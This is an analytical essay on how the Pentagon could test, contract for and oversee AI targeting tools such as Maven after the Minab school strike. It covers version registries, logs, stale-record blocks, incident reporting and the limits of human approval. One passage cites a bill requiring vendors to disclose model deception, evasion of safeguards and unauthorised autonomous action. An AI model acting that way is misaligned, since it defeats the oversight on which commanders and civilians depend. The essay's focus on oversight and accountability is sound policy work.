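The shortage of testers is the most serious practical objection to evaluating every model properly. Eight vendors that each release a new version every three months would send the Pentagon 32 versions a year. If testing each version on target summaries alone took 1,000 hours, the work would require about 18 full-time analysts. The Senate bill would give the Pentagon's operational test office a central role, but according to Liang, the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Kane and Chaudhry also complain that the Pentagon's evaluation staff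 has not grown with its number of vendors.

A buyer can also reduce the work of testing by approving fewer models for the most dangerous jobs. If the Pentagon licensed two vendors for target files instead of eight, four or five analysts could test every release, and the Pentagon would still have a spare if one vendor withdrew.

Before choosing a platform, the government could also take ownership of its *data definitions*, the agreed meanings of the labels in a database. Courtney found that the services label their data differently, so a tester who receives another service's model may have to reformat the test files before starting. Courtney proposes a binding standard for "data cards" and "model cards", short documents that describe a dataset or a model. In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) call for a common vocabulary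 across services, agencies and countries.

Definitions can also affect a commander's decision. "Revalidated", the word Kaine used about the Minab school, may suggest to a busy officer that somebody has looked at the building again, when an analyst may only have reread the file. Separate fields for "file last reviewed" and "site last observed" would have removed that ambiguity. If the government owns those fields, it can require every vendor to display them and can keep them when it changes platforms. The change is simple, but it could take a while because the official database is old.

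### In the contract

NSPM-11 already bars companies from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The people who use the model also need to be told about such changes. Under the House committee's May draft, the Pentagon would keep a registry of each model's versions, performance and security status. The registry would cover only "enterprise" platforms, which serve many parts of the department, and would exclude software for a single mission. GenAI.mil clearly qualifies, but the Pentagon could argue either way about Maven.

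Courtney would add an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the components in an AI system. It would have shown whether Claude or Grok was running inside Maven on a given day of the Iran war. That would help investigators, as well as an officer who has learned one model's typical mistakes and needs to know when another has replaced it.

A vendor may know about faults that the buyer's tests have missed. S. 4656, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would apparently require companies to disclose "materially concerning model behavior" to the Pentagon. Its examples include deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. A model that regularly leaves dates out of summaries would be covered only by a general clause about significant risks to the department's operations. A contract for intelligence work could explicitly require the vendor to report such omissions.

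The House draft would also give investigators timely access to logs, system data and information about the model. Keeping the logs would be cheap, because a few ordinary hard disks could hold a year of text even at Maven's peak of 20 billion tokens, or roughly 80 gigabytes, a day. After the Minab strike, logs would probably have shown within days what Maven had displayed about the school and whether a language model had handled the file, though they would not have prevented the strike.

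The vendor also needs to hear about faults, which secrecy makes difficult but not impossible. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, so a few cleared engineers could have read reports of Claude's mistakes without seeing the full logs.

Rights to test are harder to secure. An evaluator may want to see how a platform chooses the records it passes to the model, but the supplier may regard that method as a trade secret. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both versions of the 2027 defense authorization bill would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights let the government use technical data for its own purposes and share it with other contractors. The Senate Armed Services Committee would also make contractors justify any restrictions on technical data.

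It is unclear how much of this would apply to a language model. Congress wrote these provisions largely with the repair of military equipment in mind. Field also notes that the Senate's text doesn't address how the rights would pass down to commercial suppliers and subcontractors, which would typically provide any model inside Palantir's platform. The House bill limits the contract clauses that apply to commercial products. A buyer that wants to test a model on target files, or to let an outside evaluator do so, should therefore write that right into the contract.

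Suppliers may refuse to grant testing rights. The Pentagon could probably get them from most of its eight AI vendors, because those vendors compete with one another. It has less leverage over Palantir, the only listed bidder for the 2024 Maven contract, and a small country has even less. NATO could help by writing standard clauses for all its members' contracts, because a supplier willing to lose one Baltic customer would hesitate to lose all 32 members.

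An exit plan sets out how the buyer would replace the supplier. Hegseth's January strategy already requires program managers to insist on interfaces that other companies can connect to without the main contractor's help. Connecting a new model is the easy part of a switch, so a headquarters could also hold an annual drill in which it runs one job on a second vendor's model for a week, compares the answers and records how long the switch took. Such practice might have cut the time it took to stop using Claude from seven months to a few weeks.

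One of the cheapest clauses would state who is responsible for the data. It would name the office that keeps each database current, state whether the platform must display that database's warnings, and list the checks that the software does not perform. If the Maven contract had stated that Palantir was not responsible for the underlying data, and officers had learned this in training, fewer of them would have expected the software to flag the contradiction at Minab, though they would still have needed a current record.

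### In use

A platform can show the source and date of every claim. US analysts already have to describe their sources, so this would apply the same rule to software. The reader can then see that the label "army depot" rests on a seven-year-old image, and ask for a newer one. This works best when the date is next to the claim, because few officers will open the original record of every target on a long list.

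A stronger version stops a target from going forward if nobody has observed the site recently enough. If a share *r* of military buildings changes use each year, and nobody has looked at a site for *a* years, then

chance that the record is stale = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵃ

Suppose one building in 200 changes use each year. A ten-year-old record then has a 4.9 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 0.5 per cent for a one-year-old record. In a list of 1,000 targets, that is about 49 wrong records against five. To observe 10,000 fixed targets once a year, a force would need to examine about 27 sites a day, which seems manageable for a country with many satellites. Observing each target every three months would require examining about 110 sites a day and would leave one or two wrong records per 1,000 targets.

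A block of this kind might well have saved the school, as long as it counted time from the last observation and not from a later review of the file. Commanders had warnings in February but bypassed them to save time. A block should therefore require a named officer to override it separately for each target and give a reason. Overriding it for 300 stale targets at a minute each would take five hours, so an officer might find it easier to check some of them. A commander could still order a junior officer to click through all 300, but the log would record this.

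Mandatory target vetting would take more time. The intelligence agencies would vet 1,000 targets in about 50 batches, each normally taking ten working days, so they could not vet every target in a large war. They could vet fixed targets whose records have passed the age limit, which would have included the Minab compound. The commander would then no longer have to guess which ordinary-looking files are risky. Vetting might still have missed the error at Minab, since the DIA had supplied the wrong label and could have repeated its mistake. But the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would also have voted, and it had good reason to compare recent images.

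Some armed forces have assigned staff to disagree. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after the surprise attack of 1973. The office did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023, which suggests that a dissenter also needs access to someone who will act on the warning. On a targeting staff, one analyst per shift could take a sample of recommended targets and look for evidence that each is civilian. The analyst would need outside sources, because rereading the same file would probably lead to the same answer.

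A simpler form of dissent is an analyst's report that a target looks doubtful, which could automatically suspend the target until somebody resolves the doubt. If the 2019 note on Minab had done this, the school would almost certainly have been off the list years before the war. This may be the best value of all the proposals, since the military had already paid for the analysis. Some reports would be mistaken, and each mistaken report would take a valid target off the list for a few days.

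A limit on tempo would stop a headquarters from approving more targets in a day than its staff can examine properly. Hardly anyone in government proposes one, although it would do the most to protect the other checks. In Iran, US forces struck about 325 targets a day after the opening phase. Fourteen people working 12-hour shifts could spend half an hour on each, but that is only enough time to reread the file. If comparing a site with fresh evidence takes four hours, the same number of targets needs about 108 people, five times the size of the targeting cell in the Army's Maven exercises.

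The usual objection to such limits, that delay in war gets people killed, is much stronger for missile launchers than for buildings. Central Command could have examined the first day's 1,000 targets in advance, at four hours each, with 11 analysts working 12-hour days for a month. A sensible limit would therefore exempt moving targets that threaten troops or civilians, and apply in full to fixed targets unless staff had recently checked them. A force that prepares well could then still strike quickly.

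Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI planning tools need congressional oversight, but he worried that restrictions would stay in place after the technology improved. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying each restriction to a measured result. For instance, a command could shorten its reviews once its own trials showed that errors had fallen below a set rate.

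### After a strike

The House bill would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents, modelled partly on existing safety programmes. The May draft would protect service members, civilian staff and contractors who report problems in good faith. For the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that the fix works before continuing to use the system. Congress would receive an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031. The Senate's version would set up a similar repository that also records near misses.

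The value of these programmes depends on what counts as an incident. Under the House draft, an event qualifies if an AI system causes unintended harm, breaks its approved limits, seriously degrades a mission or could foreseeably have done serious damage. The Pentagon could argue that the Minab strike does not qualify because Maven worked as designed and the old database caused the harm. A better definition would cover any strike on the wrong place if AI had handled the target file, whatever the cause. Investigators could decide afterwards how much the software had contributed.

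With that wider definition, incident reports might have prevented the Minab strike. If users who came across very old target data in Syria in the mid-2010s had reported each case to a single office, that office would have had years to notice the pattern and press for checks on old records. The draft's emphasis on non-punitive reporting is sensible, because an officer who expects punishment has a strong reason to describe a near miss as a routine correction.

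Publishing an inquiry spreads such lessons further. Kaine asked Hegseth when the Minab report would come out, who still had to approve it and by what criteria. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide some details, such as what its satellites can see, but it can redact these and publish the rest. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people, Central Command published a redacted report of about 3,000 pages in less than seven months. More than nine months have passed since the Minab strike. Congress could also press for publication, and Field notes that the Senate bill already restricts officials' travel until they meet certain other demands.

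Bringing back the 31 civilian-harm staff that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence lost in 2025 would cost about $6 million a year, assuming roughly $200,000 per person. That is less than 0.3 per cent of what the Pentagon has requested for Maven and its companion system in 2027. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) puts the Pentagon's spending on new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars. Congress wrote the centre into law in 2022, but the Pentagon still cut its staff, so a new law would have to set a minimum number of posts or protect the centre's budget.

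More staff would have helped at Minab only if they had updated the no-strike list and a commander had consulted it. New staff would also need time to learn the job. A proposal in the Senate bill by Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". If junior analysts no longer learn to read imagery because software does it, in ten years there may be nobody experienced enough to check the software.

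### Is human approval enough?

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the witnesses as Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston.

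In its notice, the commission asked witnesses to discuss gaps in the rules and how policymakers could address them. The notice named decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, so the hearing covered software such as Maven. None of the listed witnesses came from the Pentagon or a company that sells it AI. The commission can publicise proposals but cannot send a bill to the House floor, so any effect on the law depends on the NDAA.

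The Pentagon instead insists on "any lawful use," which leaves the limits to the law and the chain of command. There is a good case for this. A commander's legal duty to verify a target is already broader than any list of software checks. Unlike a vendor, an officer who approves a strike can face a court martial. Detailed rules can also go out of date, or stop a crew from defending itself in a situation Congress did not foresee.

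But somebody has to carry out the duty to verify, and a signature doesn't show that anyone has. Clark points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. When software does their work and one officer approves the result, most of those checks are gone, though the approval looks the same on paper. If a single officer had approved all 1,000 of the first day's targets in Iran that day, each would have received an average of 86 seconds. Officers presumably shared the work and approved many fixed targets in advance, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows how long they spent on each.

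Much of the Senate bill would not address the lack of independent intelligence checks. It would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The commanders at Minab could already do all three, and could easily have removed the school from the target list. They lacked current evidence about the building, and lacked the time or willingness to get it.

Bayes' rule can measure what approval adds, just as it can for a summary or a photograph. Suppose that 2 per cent of recommended targets are wrong, so the odds that a given target is right are 49 to 1. Then

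odds after approval = odds before × (share of right targets approved ÷ share of wrong targets approved)

A hurried officer might approve 99 per cent of the right targets and 95 per cent of the wrong ones. The odds that an approved target is right then rise only to 51 to 1, and 1.9 per cent of approved targets are still wrong. An officer with time and outside evidence might also approve 99 per cent of the right targets but only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, which raises the odds to 485 to 1 and leaves about 0.2 per cent of approved targets wrong. Both officers have formally exercised "human judgment", but the first rejected only 5 per cent of the wrong targets, while the second rejected 90 per cent.

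On this measure, the critics are right that approval without time or evidence is not a check. The Pentagon could still be right about its own officers, since some headquarters may give them enough time and evidence. It could test this by planting known errors in exercise target lists and counting how many the approving officers reject. A hundred planted errors would be enough to distinguish a headquarters that misses 10 per cent from one that misses 95 per cent. The Pentagon could give the results to Congress in secret, so that an enemy would not learn which headquarters misses the most errors.
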